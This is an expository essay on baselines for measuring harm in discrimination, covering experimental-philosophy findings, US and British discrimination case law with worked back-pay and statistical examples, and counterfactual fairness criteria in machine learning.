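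Whether an act is discrimination isn't quite the same question as whether it is wrong, but the two are hard to keep apart in practice. Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024) found, in two studies of texts and two experiments, that people no longer use the word "discrimination" purely descriptively. Calling something discrimination usually means criticising it, however philosophers define the word. People also apply the word by different standards. Jordyn Wald describes interviews and a nationally representative American survey by Lauren Valentino and Evangeline Warren, in which some participants required an intent to harm and others looked to unequal treatment or outcomes.

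Hallsson and colleagues (2025), in *Does harm or disrespect make discrimination wrong?*, asked people to judge short written scenarios and found that ordinary people think both harm and disrespect make discrimination wrong. This gives some support to a pluralist view like the hybrid account, and is evidence against the claim that common sense favors only the harm view or only the disrespect view.

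In *Moral Judgments of Discrimination*, Hallsson and Hvid report a preregistered experiment with 1,019 participants. The scenarios described gender discrimination at work and varied two kinds of disrespect, one in what the act expressed and the other in how the discriminator had deliberated. Participants of every political affiliation responded to what the act expressed, but only Independents and Republicans responded to the difference between more and less disrespectful deliberation. On this evidence, Hellman's account is closer to a shared view than Eidelson's.

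Other experiments suggest that people care a good deal about whether the discriminator has the facts right. Kuhn and Osaki (2023), in *When is Discrimination Unfair?*, surveyed people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk about race-based hiring decisions. They varied the races of those involved and the employer's motive, including how good the employer's information about group differences was. Participants across the political spectrum responded similarly to the motive. Overall, moderates and liberals were much less accepting of discrimination than conservatives, and they took into account the race of the person discriminated against.

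Nørregaard's *When Do People View Discrimination as Morally Acceptable?* reports two preregistered experiments on recruitment with Danes and Americans. Participants were more willing to accept discrimination when they learned that it reflected accurate statistics about groups, and they judged employers harshly for relying on inaccurate ones. The employer's intention made little difference. The effect of accuracy is hard to explain on a simple harm-based account, because an applicant loses the same job whether the employer's statistics are right or wrong. It doesn't straightforwardly support Eidelson or Alexander either, since an employer can make an honest mistake about statistics without valuing anyone's interests less.

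In *X-phi og begrebsanalyse i politisk teori* ("Experimental Philosophy and Conceptual Analysis in Political Theory"), Sommer describes an approach on which philosophers should start from the view closest to ordinary usage unless they have strong reasons to depart from it, though its popularity doesn't prove it true. That seems about the right weight to give these results on the moral question too. The finding that people care about harm also doesn't settle which baseline to use. Someone who reads about a rejected applicant may think she is worse off than the man who got the job, or than she would have been with a fair employer. The two comparisons usually give the same result unless an experiment deliberately separates them.

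## How courts decide whether a claimant was made worse off

Courts have to make the same comparison as philosophers at up to three points in a case. They decide whether the claimant has standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the case, and whether the defendant is liable, meaning that he broke the law. If he is liable, they choose a remedy, such as money or an order to hire the claimant. American courts don't use the same baseline for all three decisions, so a person can count as injured for one purpose and not for another.

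### Would the employer have decided the same way?

Something is a but-for cause of a decision if the decision would have been different without it. The U.S. Supreme Court made this the test for age discrimination at work in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009). Jack Gross was 54 when FBL moved him to a different post and gave many of his duties to a woman in her early forties whom he had supervised. The two received the same pay, but Gross considered the move a demotion. The trial judge told the jury to find for Gross if his age had played a part in the decision, unless FBL proved that it would have demoted him anyway. The jury awarded him $46,945. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the instruction was wrong because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 required Gross to prove that FBL would not have demoted him but for his age.

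Like the Straightforward Account, the but-for test removes the discrimination and leaves everything else in place. But the test covers only the employer's decision, whereas the Straightforward Account also covers how the rest of the claimant's life would have gone. If Sasha's employer rejected her because of her sex, her sex was a but-for cause of the rejection, and the stray bullet that would have killed her is irrelevant. The Jewish lecturer likewise missed his promotion because he was Jewish, however well he later did in America. Courts can ignore what happened afterwards because a claimant can win without showing that her life went worse overall.

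### When either reason would have been enough

Elliot's case is harder to decide under this test, because he would have lost the job even without the prejudiced vote. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). The case arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

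In 1982 Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. Her office praised her part in winning a $25 million government contract, but both her supporters and her opponents complained that she was harsh with staff. The trial judge found that this concern was genuine, but that sex stereotypes had also influenced the firm. One partner recommended "a course at charm school", and the man who explained the firm's decision to her advised her to dress more femininely and wear make-up. The firm put her candidacy on hold, and her office later refused to propose her again.

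Four of the nine justices joined the main opinion. They denied that the phrase "because of" sex in Title VII requires sex to be a but-for cause. If two forces push an object and either alone would have moved it, they argued, it can't be right that neither caused the movement. Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. The justices answered that sex only had to play a part in the decision when the firm made it. But they kept the but-for test as a defence, so the firm could escape liability entirely by proving that it would have made the same decision without considering sex.

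The burden of proof matters a great deal because nobody can observe what an employer would have done. If the evidence is evenly balanced on whether Hopkins's firm would have put her on hold without the stereotypes, the firm loses, because it must show that it probably would have. Gross loses on equally balanced evidence because the burden is on him. The justices in Hopkins's case quoted an earlier decision that justified putting the burden on the employer because the employer's own wrongdoing had made the motives hard to separate.

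The employer must show that a good reason alone would have led it to make the same decision, not just that the reason would have justified it. Suppose a firm rejects a woman who lacks a certificate that its rules require, but has hired a dozen men without one. Rejecting her for lacking the certificate might have been permissible, but the firm would probably have hired her if she had been a man. The law therefore uses the counterfactual baseline, which is what this employer would have done, rather than what a fair employer could have done.

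Congress changed the rule in 1991. As the Court explained in *Gross*, a Title VII claimant now proves a violation by showing that race, sex or another listed trait was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the employer. Proof that the employer would have acted the same way without that motive affects only the remedy. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement provisions*, a court can still declare that the employer broke the law, order it to stop discriminating, and make it pay legal fees for that part of the claim. But the court can't award damages or order the employer to hire, reinstate or promote the claimant. The trial judge in Hopkins's case had taken much the same approach before the higher courts rejected it.

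Suppose the prejudice against Elliot was racial, and the employer proves that the hungry committee member would have blocked him anyway. Hunger is a poor reason for rejecting someone, but Title VII doesn't forbid it. Elliot loses under the 1989 rule. Under the 1991 rule he gets a ruling that the employer discriminated against him, but neither the job nor compensation for not getting it. This result seems about right, and it fits the pluralist view that discrimination can be wrong without making anyone worse off, although Congress could have adopted the rule simply to discourage employers from discriminating.

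Congress amended the age discrimination law in 1991 but did not add the "motivating factor" rule, and the majority in *Gross* relied heavily on that omission. As a result, an employee whose sex and age both contributed to a demotion that would have happened anyway can establish sex discrimination but not age discrimination.

### Calculating what the claimant lost

If the discrimination did make a difference, the court has to put a number on the loss. One common remedy is back pay, the wages a claimant missed. The U.S. Code reduces it by whatever she earned in the meantime, or could have earned "with reasonable diligence". Roughly,

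back pay = wages in the lost job − the larger of actual and reasonably obtainable earnings.

Suppose the lost job paid 40,000 a year, two years have passed, and the claimant has earned 25,000 a year elsewhere. Her back pay is 80,000 − 50,000 = 30,000. If she could have found work at 35,000 a year with reasonable effort, her back pay falls to 80,000 − 70,000 = 10,000. In that case the court compares the lost job with what she could have earned, whereas the philosophical formula for harm compares it with her actual situation.

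Courts calculate back pay from what the employer would have paid without the discrimination, not from what the claimant would have earned in a just society. If a fair wage for the job were only 35,000 but the employer would have paid 40,000, the court would still start from 40,000. Charlie gets no back pay because her weak application would have failed anyway, even though the sexism she grew up with helps explain why it was weak.

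Later good luck affects back pay but not liability. If the Jewish lecturer could sue under a law like this one, he would win, but his higher American salary would reduce his back pay to zero. Courts applying the law make two comparisons that the Straightforward Account treats as one. They look at the university's decision to determine whether it discriminated against him, and at what happened afterward to measure his financial loss.

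In Hopkins's case the justices also recalled why the Court had adopted a similar rule for government employees dismissed for what they say. The Court had not wanted a dismissed teacher to end up better off for having spoken than if he had said nothing. This is a strong argument for using the counterfactual baseline in remedies.

### How much disadvantage is enough?

Some employees keep their jobs and salaries but lose smaller benefits. From 2008 to 2017, Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow worked as a plainclothes officer in the intelligence division of the St. Louis police. A new commander wanted to replace her with a man, and the department moved her to a uniformed post. Her rank and pay stayed the same, but she lost her contact with senior officials, her take-home car and her regular hours. The lower courts ruled against her because she had not shown a "materially significant disadvantage".

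In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer under Title VII has to show some harm to an identifiable term or condition of her employment, but the harm need not be significant. A law firm concludes in a note published by JD Supra that any forced transfer that leaves an employee "worse off" will probably be enough, even if her salary and benefits don't change.

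This is close to what philosophers call a local harm. It still requires a baseline, but the Court didn't have to choose one in Muldrow's case, because she was presumably worse off than she had been before the transfer and also worse off than she would have been if she had stayed. Suppose instead that the department had been about to take the cars away from everyone in the intelligence division. Muldrow would then have lost hers even if she had stayed, so it would be odd to count that loss as an effect of the transfer.

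The Court derived the harm requirement from the words "discriminate against", which it takes to mean treating someone worse. The requirement therefore helps determine which acts are discrimination, as the disadvantage condition in Lippert-Rasmussen's definition does, but neither explains why those acts are wrong.

British judges have required claimants to prove even less. In *R (Equal Opportunities Commission) v Birmingham City Council* (1989), the council provided 540 places for boys at its selective grammar schools and only 360 for girls. It argued that the commission hadn't shown that selective schools were better than other schools. In the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Goff said the commission didn't have to show this, because it was enough that girls did not have the same opportunities as boys. The commission also didn't have to prove that the council meant to discriminate.

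If Birmingham's other schools were just as good, a girl who missed out on a grammar school was no worse off overall, like the applicants Helen sent to Oxford. But the council still discriminated against her. The British and American approaches may differ only slightly, because an American court could treat a lost opportunity as some harm in itself.

An interpersonal comparison is also easier to apply in the Birmingham case, because it only requires comparing the girls' 360 places with the boys' 540. To say how many girls the policy deprived of a place, we have to know what the council would have done instead. If it had divided the same 900 places equally, 90 more girls would have had one. If it had raised the girls' total to 540, the figure would be 180. Either way, many of the girls without a place would still not have had one, even though the council discriminated against them too.

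### Losing a fair contest

American judges also rely on unequal opportunity when they decide who may sue. Jacksonville, Florida, reserved 10 percent of its contract spending for minority-owned businesses. An association of building contractors, most of whose members didn't qualify, challenged the policy. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the association hadn't shown that any member would have won a contract without the policy.

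In *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors of America v. Jacksonville* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a contractors' association had standing to challenge a city's bidding policy without showing that its members would otherwise have won contracts. The injury was the contractors' inability to compete on an equal footing. They only had to show that they were able and ready to bid and that the policy stopped them from doing so on equal terms.

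This injury seems to be the unequal treatment itself, because the Court's test doesn't depend on a firm's chance of winning. A firm that always bids too high has almost no chance, and the policy still denies it equal treatment. Identifying the injury therefore requires a comparison with other firms, but no counterfactual about who would have won. Ishida instead measures harm as a lost chance. If ten equally good firms would have competed for a contract worth 100,000 in profit, excluding one of them deprives it of a one-in-ten chance, worth 10,000 on average.

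A claimant who wants compensation for a past decision must show more than an inability to compete on an equal footing. François Lesage, a white immigrant from Africa, applied to a doctoral programme at the University of Texas that considered applicants' race. There were 223 applicants for about 20 places, and at least 73 of them had higher grades and higher test scores than Lesage. A member of the admissions committee described his letters of recommendation as weak. But the appeals court held that the strength of his application was irrelevant, because anyone rejected at a stage where race counted had suffered an "implied injury", the inability to compete on an equal footing.

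The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Texas v. Lesage* (1999). It held that if the university would have rejected Lesage under a race-neutral policy, the university was not liable and owed him no damages. Christina Whitman points out in *An Essay on Texas v. Lesage* that the Court refused to treat this as a question about the remedy alone. She quotes its statement that there was "no cognizable injury warranting relief". But the Court added that someone who asks a court to stop a continuing programme need only show that it puts them on an unequal footing.

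One kind of case concerns future competitions and the other concerns past ones, which partly justifies counting the unequal footing as an injury only in the first. Nobody knows in advance who would win a fair competition, so a court that waited for proof could never stop an unfair one before it happened. Afterwards there is often good evidence of who would have won, and a court can use it to decide what the claimant lost. This explains why Lesage should get no money for the lost place, but not why the university wasn't liable at all, when an employer in the same position would be liable under the 1991 rule.

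The results differ widely even if everyone agrees that discrimination played a part in a rejection and that the applicant would have failed anyway:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Race or sex discrimination by an employer, 1989 rule | Employer not liable |
| Race or sex discrimination by an employer, 1991 rule | Employer liable, but owes no damages |
| Age discrimination by an employer | Employer not liable |
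| Damages from a state university under the Constitution | University not liable |
| Order to stop a continuing race-based programme | Applicant can sue if ready to compete again |

### The expected share of a workforce

When the evidence of discrimination is an employer's overall record, the court has to decide what a fair record would look like. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) concerned a school district in suburban St. Louis that had hired its first Black teacher in 1969. By the 1973 school year, 22 of its 1,231 teachers, or 1.8 percent, were Black. The government argued that the district was deliberately discriminating.

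The trial judge compared the district's teachers with its pupils, of whom just over 2 percent were Black, and saw nothing suspicious. The Supreme Court held that the teachers should have been compared with qualified teachers in the local labour market, because pupils aren't candidates for teaching jobs. That market could plausibly be defined in two ways. In St. Louis County, 5.7 percent of teachers were Black if the city was excluded and 15.4 percent if it was included, partly because the city's school district tried to keep its teaching staff half Black.

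Title VII had applied to public employers only since March 1972, so the Court wanted to know about hiring after that date. Over the next two school years, 3.7 percent of the district's new teachers were Black. To see how much the choice of market matters, suppose the district hired 400 teachers in that time, 15 of them Black. If each new teacher has the same probability *p* of being Black, independently of the others, the expected number of Black teachers is 400*p*. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number typically differs from the expected one by chance, is √(400*p*(1 − *p*)).

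| Comparison group | Black share | Expected hires | Actual hires | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pupils in the district | 2.3% | 9 | 15 | 1.9 above |
| Teachers in the county only | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 1.7 below |
| Teachers in the county and city | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 6.5 below |

Chance would produce 15 or fewer Black teachers about one time in twenty if the market were the county alone, and practically never if it included the city. The article *What Happened in Hazelwood* describes the Court's discussion of this kind of calculation, called a binomial test, and reports that such tests became increasingly common in discrimination cases afterwards. The Court sent the case back to the trial judge to choose between the two markets.

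The Court's reasoning doesn't support treating the expected share as the just share, as if a fair district must have the same proportion of Black teachers as the labor market. The Court repeated from an earlier case that fair hiring would ordinarily, in time, produce a workforce "more or less representative" of the local population, but that Title VII doesn't require one. The employer can rebut the figures with another explanation. According to a summary of the U.S. Supreme Court decision, a public employer that hires fairly once Title VII applies to it does not violate the law, even if its staff was formerly all white. The employer's explanation and the date of the hiring would matter less if the expected share were the just share.

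The share is better understood as evidence of whom the district would have hired if it had ignored race, which is the counterfactual baseline. This also explains the dispute over the city. The city's policy matters if it drew Black teachers away from jobs they would otherwise have taken in Hazelwood, whether or not the policy was just. If discrimination had kept Black people out of teaching, the just share might be much higher than 5.7 percent, but the court takes the existing supply of teachers as given, just as the Straightforward Account does with a rejected applicant's bad schooling.

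A judge still has to decide how much of the past to take as given. The Court said that figures on who had applied to Hazelwood would be "very relevant", though the record contained no clear ones. Justice White (1977), in an opinion published with *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, agreed with the result but had reservations about how little attention the Court paid to such figures. Applicant figures would show more directly how the district treated people who wanted to work there. But Hazelwood had recruited at mostly white colleges and had not seriously recruited at either of Missouri's two mostly Black ones. If few Black teachers applied for that reason, a comparison with applicants would leave out part of what the district did.

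Even with the right expected share, a court can't tell which applicants were denied jobs because of discrimination. On the county figure, the district in the example hired about 8 fewer Black teachers than expected, but it would have rejected most applicants of every race even without discrimination. For the 1972–73 school year, 2,373 people applied for 282 jobs. The government put forward 55 Black applicants as individual victims. The trial judge found discrimination against none of them, and the appeals court found it against 16.

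## Counterfactual fairness and the counterfactual baseline

Computer programs now make or guide many decisions about loans, jobs and university places. In machine learning, a program learns from past cases to predict something about a new one, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Researchers have proposed many mathematical conditions that fair predictions should meet, and Kamishima links two families of them to the two baselines. He matches the situation in which nobody had discriminated with counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction about a person would have been the same if her protected attribute, such as her race or sex, had been different. He matches the just outcome with association-based fairness, which requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute.

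Kamishima states this in one sentence without arguing for it, because his article is mainly about formalizing the principle of treating like cases alike. He does give two reasons for thinking that fairness in machine learning is about harm rather than disrespect. First, some people find it disrespectful to represent a person by numbers, and anyone who accepts that view can't apply machine learning to people at all. Second, researchers developed fairness techniques to meet legal concepts that he connects with harm, such as but-for causation in *Gross* and the statistical disparities in *Hazelwood*.

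Neither reason seems strong. The objection to numbers comes from one view about disrespect, and other views allow them. Thomsen's test for disrespect, for example, compares two ratios. Both legal cases concerned whether an employer had discriminated, which American courts decide separately from how much worse off the discrimination made anyone.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) divides the field differently from Kamishima, separating definitions that limit the effect of decisions on disparities from definitions that limit the effect of protected attributes on decisions. Counterfactual fairness fits naturally in the second group, whose description doesn't mention how well anyone fares. Pairing counterfactual fairness with the counterfactual baseline could still be right, even if the reasons for it are weak. Both compare a person with herself in another situation, so it is worth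 checking whether that situation is the same.

### Causal models and the definition

The definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. It relies on a structural causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each quantity depends on its causes. The model has three parts:

- background variables *U*, which the model doesn't explain and nobody observes directly;
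- observed variables, including the protected attribute *A* and the person's other features *X*;
- functions, one for each observed variable, that give its value from the values of its causes.

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value while leaving every other equation unchanged. If we intervene on *A*, only *A* and the variables that depend on it can change.

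Let Ŷ be the prediction, and let Ŷ with the subscript *A*←*a*′ be the prediction that would result from setting *A* to *a*′. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with features *x* and attribute *a*,

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every possible prediction *y* and every other value *a*′ that the attribute could take. The left side describes the person as she is, and the right side describes her with a different attribute. Both sides use the same evidence about her, which appears after the vertical bar, so the comparison is intrapersonal.

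### One applicant and one cutoff

Suppose an employer gives every applicant a written test and hires everyone who scores at least 65. Members of one group (*A* = 1) mostly went to worse schools than everyone else (*A* = 0), and this costs them 10 points:

*X* = *U* − 10*A*.

Here *X* is the test score and *U* is what the person would have scored without the disadvantage. An applicant with *A* = 1 scores 60, and the employer rejects her. Working out how she would have done with *A* = 0 takes three steps:

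1. *Abduction* infers the background from the evidence. Since 60 = *U* − 10, her *U* is 70.
2. *Action* sets *A* to 0 and leaves the equation for the score alone.
3. *Prediction* works out the result. Her score would be 70 − 0 = 70, which is above the cutoff.

She fails as she is and would pass with *A* = 0, so the employer's rule is not counterfactually fair.

The definition uses probabilities because the evidence usually leaves some doubt about a person's background. Suppose bad schools lowered some people's scores by 10 points and others' by only 2, and the evidence suggests she is equally likely to be in either group. Without this effect, she would have scored either 70 or 62, giving her a 50 percent chance of passing. Her actual chance is zero, so the rule still violates the definition.

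Deleting the protected attribute from the employer's data wouldn't help, because the employer never used it. Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things the attribute doesn't affect. The employer could therefore apply the cutoff to *U* instead and hire everyone for whom *X* + 10*A* is at least 65. This lowers the pass mark to 55 for the disadvantaged group, so the employer now has to use the attribute to be fair. That may be a legal problem. In a discussion of European law in *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) write that models currently may not use protected attributes.

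In another example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively or have more accidents than anyone else. The insurer overcharges them if it looks only at the car's colour, but if it also looks at race, it can separate aggressive drivers from people who just like red.

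All of this depends on the equations being right, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If bad schools lowered the applicant's score by 4 points rather than 10, she would have scored 64 without them and still failed. Nobody can check the figure by observing her, because she took the test only once, with the schooling she had.

### Whether the criterion matches the baseline

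To apply the counterfactual baseline to this applicant, we have to find a discriminatory act and remove it. But the employer would have rejected anyone who scored 60, so on Lippert-Rasmussen's definition the employer hasn't directly discriminated against her, and there is nothing to remove on the Straightforward Account. The No-Discrimination Baseline Account also removes later discrimination, but it leaves her schooling unchanged because that came before the test. On both accounts, she still has a score of 60 and no job. Counterfactual fairness gives a different result because changing *A* also undoes the effect of her schooling.

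Whether an employer satisfies the criterion can therefore depend on what other people did years earlier, as Kusner and colleagues intend. In their loan example, prejudiced employers turn away qualified people from one group, and people without jobs are more likely to default. A bank that predicts defaults accurately will rate members of that group as riskier. Counterfactual fairness forbids this, even if nobody at the bank is prejudiced. On the counterfactual baseline, we would hold the employers responsible for the lost jobs and probably for the loan refusals that followed.

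How far back the criterion reaches depends on when we imagine the attribute changing. Rahmattalabi (2022) emphasizes the importance of this timing in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, a summary of work with Alice Xiang. If the applicant joins the other group on the morning of the test, her score stays at 60 and she still fails. If she belongs to it from birth, she scores 70. The equation *X* = *U* − 10*A* assumes the earlier change, because it attributes the effects of her whole schooling to *A*. Kusner and colleagues even suggest that if race is a protected attribute, the race of a person's mother should be one too, because it is a cause of the person's own race. Taken literally, this leads to the problem we met when trying to remove sexism from earlier generations, because the person would probably not have existed if her mother had been of another race.

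Charlie, for example, sent in the weakest application after a childhood of hearing that engineering was for men. If she had been a boy, nobody would have told her that, and her application might have been much better. If so, her rejection violates counterfactual fairness even though she is no worse off on the counterfactual baseline. In this respect, counterfactual fairness is closer to the just-outcome baseline, which Kamishima assigns to the other family.

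But changing someone's group leaves the injustice in place. Suppose the gap of 10 points exists because the authorities spend too much of a fixed school budget on children with *A* = 0, and dividing the money fairly would lower those children's scores by 5 points and raise the others' by 5. The applicant would then have scored 65 in a just society. Counterfactual fairness instead compares her 60 with 70, the score she would have had if the injustice had favoured her.

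The criterion also compares predictions, whereas a baseline for harm compares how well people fare. If Sasha's employer rejected her for being a woman, the decision violates counterfactual fairness because it would have been different had she been a man. This is true even though a bullet would have killed her on the job, because the employer's decision didn't depend on that. Helen's admissions decisions at Cambridge also violate the criterion, although the applicants she rejects do just as well at Oxford. Her decisions violate it even in the version where dark-skinned applicants get an extra offer and end up better off.

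Any difference in the prediction violates counterfactual fairness, whether it helps or hurts the person. Consider a man with *A* = 0 who scores 70 and gets the job. With *A* = 1 he would have scored 60 and failed, so the employer's rule violates counterfactual fairness in his case too, even though hiring him did not make him worse off. To measure harm with the criterion, we would have to assign a level of wellbeing to each decision and count only the losses. We would still be removing the trait instead of the act, which gave the wrong answer for the woman with the women-only grant.

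The correspondence is therefore loose at best. Counterfactual fairness seems closer to the part of the definition of discrimination that requires the treatment to be *because of* a trait. In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from Eidelson's account. He reads Eidelson as holding that wrongful discrimination involves worse treatment, a trait that helps explain the treatment, and a failure to respect the person's standing. A prediction violates counterfactual fairness when it meets the first two conditions, so the criterion detects discrimination in a neutral sense but does not test for what makes it wrong. This seems right, although the neutral sense has to be broad enough to include an employer who applies the same cutoff to everyone.

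Counterfactual fairness also differs somewhat from the but-for test in *Gross*. Kusner and colleagues use the causal framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a passage quoted in an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), Pearl cites a court decision in which the question is whether the employer would have treated an employee of another race in the same way if "everything else had been the same". If everything else includes the test score, our applicant scores 60 whatever her group, and by that standard there was no discrimination. Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only what the attribute doesn't affect, so her score changes.

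### Choosing which effects to undo

Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness let the user undo only some of an attribute's effects, because undoing all of them can seem excessive. A path is a chain of arrows in the causal graph that leads from the attribute to the decision. The user decides which paths are unfair, changes the attribute along only those paths, and checks whether the decision changes.

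Suppose the applicant lost 7 of the 10 points because of underfunded schools and the other 3 because she took fewer mathematics courses, as people in her group tend to do. Her group then affects the employer's decision through two paths, her schools and her courses.

| Effects undone | Her score would be | Decision | Is the rule fair to her? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Only direct use of *A* by the employer | 60 | Reject | Yes |
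| Courses | 63 | Reject | Yes |
| Schools | 67 | Hire | No |
| Schools and courses | 70 | Hire | No |

The mathematics doesn't determine which row to use. The analyst keeps only the effects carried along paths "deemed 'fair'", as another essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes it. The employer may perhaps hold the applicant's choice of courses against her if it was up to her, but her choice looks more like Charlie's half-hearted application if her teachers told her that mathematics wasn't for people like her. Beigang mentions a related approach on which a path is unfair only if it runs through a proxy, a variable that stands in for the attribute, as a postcode can for race, but we then have to decide what counts as a proxy.

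Kamishima's pairing works best for the version in the top row. That version undoes only the employer's direct use of the attribute and, like the Straightforward Account, leaves the applicant's schooling and choices as they were. In ordinary hiring cases, the two will usually give the same result. Each lower row removes more past injustice and fits the pairing less well. But to choose a row, the user must already have decided which parts of the applicant's history the employer should answer for, and much of the disagreement about baselines is over that question.

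### Experiments with two kinds of comparator

José Álvarez and Salvatore Ruggieri have measured how much this choice matters. A test for discrimination typically compares the person who complains with a real or imaginary comparator from another group. Álvarez and Ruggieri distinguish a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparator, who differs from her only in the trait, from a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, whose other features also change to reflect the trait's effects.

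In one example, a university denies tenure to Clara, who has published 12 papers. Mike has also published 12, and the university denied him tenure too, so he is evidence against her claim of discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that women in academia lose more working time to parenthood than men do. If we adjust for this, her comparator might be Vincent, who has 18 papers and got tenure.

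The researchers compare two procedures for applying the idea to large datasets. For each woman, situation testing finds the *k* women and the *k* men most similar to her and checks whether the women's rejection rate is higher than the men's. Counterfactual situation testing finds the women in the same way, but it uses a causal model to work out, by abduction, action and prediction, what her own figures would have been had she been a man. It then finds the *k* men most similar to those figures.

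Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, tried both on invented data for 5,000 loan applicants. They built in a disadvantage that lowers women's salaries by $15,000 on average and reduces their bank balances. The bank's program ignores sex and approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000. It rejected 60.9 percent of the women and 39.2 percent of the men. When the researchers recalculated each woman's salary and balance as if she had been a man, the women's rejection rate fell to 38.7 percent.

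With groups of 50, situation testing detected possible discrimination against 84 women, and counterfactual situation testing detected it against 342. Counterfactual fairness, which compares each woman only with her own male counterpart, detected it against 376, or 22 percent of the women. That percentage matches the fall in their rejection rate.

A better counterfactual position doesn't always change the decision. One woman in the paper has a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048. As a man, she would have had $50,796 and $13,852. Those figures come to $120,056 under the bank's rule, so the bank would still have turned her down. When the researchers included each woman and her counterpart in the groups being compared, with *k* = 15, they detected 420 cases, which were all 376 violations of counterfactual fairness and 44 others. In those 44, the decision would have been the same if the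 woman had been a man, but men in a similar position to her counterpart did better than women in a similar position to her.

The other experiment in *Mutatis Mutandis* used real records of 21,790 law school applicants, of whom 43.8 percent were women and 16.1 percent were non-white. The admission decisions were invented, using a rule that gave 60 percent of the weight to university grades and 40 percent to the admission test, with a cutoff of 20.8 based on the entry standard of a top law school. The table shows the number of possible discrimination cases in both experiments when the complainants and their counterparts are left out of the groups.

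| Data and trait | Group size *k* | Only the trait changed | Its effects changed too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loans, sex | 50 | 84 | 342 |
| Law school, race | 50 | 61 | 337 |
| Law school, race | 500 | 108 | 605 |
| Law school, sex | 25 | 117 | 106 |
| Law school, sex | 50 | 229 | 253 |
| Law school, sex | 500 | 492 | 605 |

Adjusting the comparator multiplies the number of cases by more than five for race but makes little difference for sex, where it slightly reduces the number with the smallest groups. This is because, in the causal model, being non-white lowers grades by 0.22 and the test score by 4.64, so imagining a non-white applicant as white raises the combined score by 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 4.64, or about 2 points. Being a woman raises grades by 0.13 and lowers the test score by 0.61, so imagining a woman as a man adds only about 0.17.

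These numbers mostly show the effect of the choice of comparator and are only weak evidence about discrimination by banks or law schools. Both decision rules ignore sex and race, so a man and a woman with the same figures always get the same decision. A perfect trait-only comparator would therefore have found no cases, and those found by situation testing must come from imperfect matches. The extra cases under the adjusted comparator reflect the disadvantages that the causal model links to race or sex. On the Straightforward Account, no discriminatory act by the bank made any of those 376 women worse off. Álvarez and Ruggieri treat the results only as initial evidence, which a university could answer by justifying its criteria, and they don't claim that the adjusted comparator is always better.

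### Can we change someone's race and keep the rest?

Critics of these methods doubt that changing a person's race or sex in a model makes sense. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the usual approach to detecting racial discrimination is wrong because it relies on imagining a change of race in otherwise identical people. For Kohler-Hausmann, calling an act "discrimination" both describes and condemns it, so detecting discrimination requires a theory of what racial categories are and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given what those categories are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, similarly complain that computer scientists have argued at length about fairness between groups but paid little attention to what a group is.

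Many social scientists avoid the idea of changing a person's race by studying what happens when a decision-maker *perceives* someone as Black or white. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that people don't perceive race separately from everything else. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches, who shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a stick, with or without a pointed hat. Those who see the hat see a witch casting a spell, not the same behaviour plus a hat.

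Making two people alike in one respect can make them different in another. Suppose a prosecutor reads two files, one about a Black arrestee and one about a white arrestee, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may expect to find the Black arrestee there and be surprised by the white one. Or suppose prosecutors charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees who have the same number of previous arrests. Whether this is discrimination against white people depends on whether prosecutors may take into account that the police arrest Black people more readily. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude only that researchers have to defend a view about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, not that testing for discrimination is impossible.

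The argument also raises a difficulty for the counterfactual baseline. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject a sharp line between discrimination by prosecutors and discrimination at earlier stages, since past policing shaped what prosecutors now perceive. The Straightforward Account relies on such a line when it removes one person's act and leaves the past unchanged. I think we can still use the line to decide who should answer for what, because we can imagine a prosecutor who was shaped by the same history and still decides fairly. But we then need to specify what deciding fairly would be, which the baseline doesn't do.

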